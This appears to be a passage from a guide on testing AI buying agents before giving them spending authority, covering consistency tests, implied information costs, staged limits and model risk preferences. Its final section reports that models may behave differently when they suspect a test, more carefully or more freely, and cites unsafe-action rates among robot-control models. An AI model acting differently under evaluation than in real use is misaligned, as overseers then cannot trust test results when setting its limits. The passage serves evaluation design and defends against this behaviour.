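Some cost of information would make the choices optimal if and only if both conditions hold. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, people judged whether a display of 100 balls contained 49 or 51 red ones. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 71% when it earned 40. Their average payoffs from the two problems add up to 5 × 0.67 + 40 × 0.71 = 31.75 points. Swapping the accuracies would lower the total to 30.35, so these choices meet the second condition.

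This proves little about an agent, as the supplier example shows. Suppose the company is considering a small contract with the usual payoffs and a large one with twice the payoffs. A credit report costs $4,000 for either contract, but is worth $2,900 for the small one and $5,800 for the large one. The company should buy it only for the large contract.

| Agent buys the report for | Passes both conditions | Company's average loss |
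|---|---|---|
| Neither contract | Yes | $1,800 |
| Both contracts | Yes | $1,100 |
| Large contract only | Yes | $0 |
| Small contract only | No | $2,900 |

The agent that never buys acts as if the report cost more than $5,800, and the agent that always buys acts as if it cost less than $2,900. Both make consistent choices, but neither uses the company's actual cost. The test detects a problem only with the last agent, because swapping its information between the contracts would raise the total payoff.

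The method is more useful when the tester compares the implied cost with the real one. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that Caplin and Dean also derived limits on relative information costs from choices. An agent that buys the report only for the large contract acts as if it cost between $2,900 and $5,800. If the report's full cost is $1,000, the agent is treating it as at least 2.9 times as expensive as it is, and the company forgoes $1,900 on the small contract.

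*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they favoured low prices or high quality. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while other models that also chose decisively averaged up to $346. A traveller who wanted the cheapest adequate room and one who wanted comfort would need different agents, or at least different instructions.

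Models also have their own risk preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models ranked the options consistently, and all were risk-averse, though to different degrees. An agent that applied its own risk aversion to the supplier decision might pay up to $3,990 for a report worth $2,900 to a company that doesn't share that aversion. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, so a developer can sometimes correct the default if the principal specifies the attitude it wants.

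### Checks before giving an agent more authority

The payoffs in a test may also fail to capture what the principal wants. To check, the tester can ask a manager to decide 30 purchase requests without seeing the agent's choices, then repeat a few later to check the manager's consistency. If the manager refuses a $2,500 report that the calculation values at $2,900, the company may be short of cash, or the manager may have underestimated the risk. The company should find out which before changing the agent, then add any missing preference to the mandate.

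Examples of past choices can help an agent match what its principal wants. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user. The models would pay more for extra features after seeing a history of expensive choices or a description of a business traveller, and less after seeing cheap choices or a description of a student on a tight budget. These shifts were in the expected directions, but an agent can still move too far or not far enough, so the tester should run the comparison again on requests the agent hasn't seen.

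Next, the agent can work on real tasks while software records the purchases it attempts and blocks the payments. The agent often needs to see what one purchase provides before it can choose the next, so the software can return files saved from earlier jobs, or a person can buy the items the agent requests. Otherwise, the trial tests only the first purchase in each task.

Real payments can then begin in stages:

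1. The agent proposes purchases, and a person approves every one.
2. It buys items up to $20 without approval.
3. It gets a higher limit for kinds of purchase on which it has a good record and has passed matched-pair tests at the new prices.

If a random sample of 59 purchases contains no errors, the agent's error rate is plausibly no higher than 5%. At that rate, an agent with a $20 limit would lose at most about $1 per purchase on average, even if each error wasted the whole price. With a $600 limit, the average loss could reach $30. Keeping it to $1 would require an error rate below one in 600, and supporting that would take a random sample of about 1,800 purchases with no errors. Most companies would find it easier to keep approving the expensive purchases themselves.

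The agent should go through the matched pairs and the trial without payments again whenever its model changes. Kireyev found that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 a night for one more point in a hotel's review score, GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222, and GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500. A company that switched to a smaller model to save on computing could therefore have an agent that spends much more on quality.

### When the agent suspects a test

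All of these checks assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does with real money. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that detects a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. A buying agent that suspects the money is fake could therefore be more careful than usual or spend more freely.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the episodes themselves could have differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which models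 behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Realistic trials reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with traditional tests of GPT-5.2 and found that the simulated deployments were much closer to real use on three measures of test awareness. This suggests testing a buying agent on real tasks with payments blocked, rather than in an invented shop with obviously artificial sellers.

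The tester can use another matched pair to check whether the agent buys differently when it suspects a test. One version of the supplier decision is labeled as a test, and the other looks like ordinary work. The agent's purchases should be the same in both. Once the agent is handling real money, the principal can occasionally add a decision with a known right answer to the agent's normal work. If the agent declines worthless reports in 95% of obvious tests but only 80% of hidden ones, the principal should use the 80% figure when setting the agent's limits.
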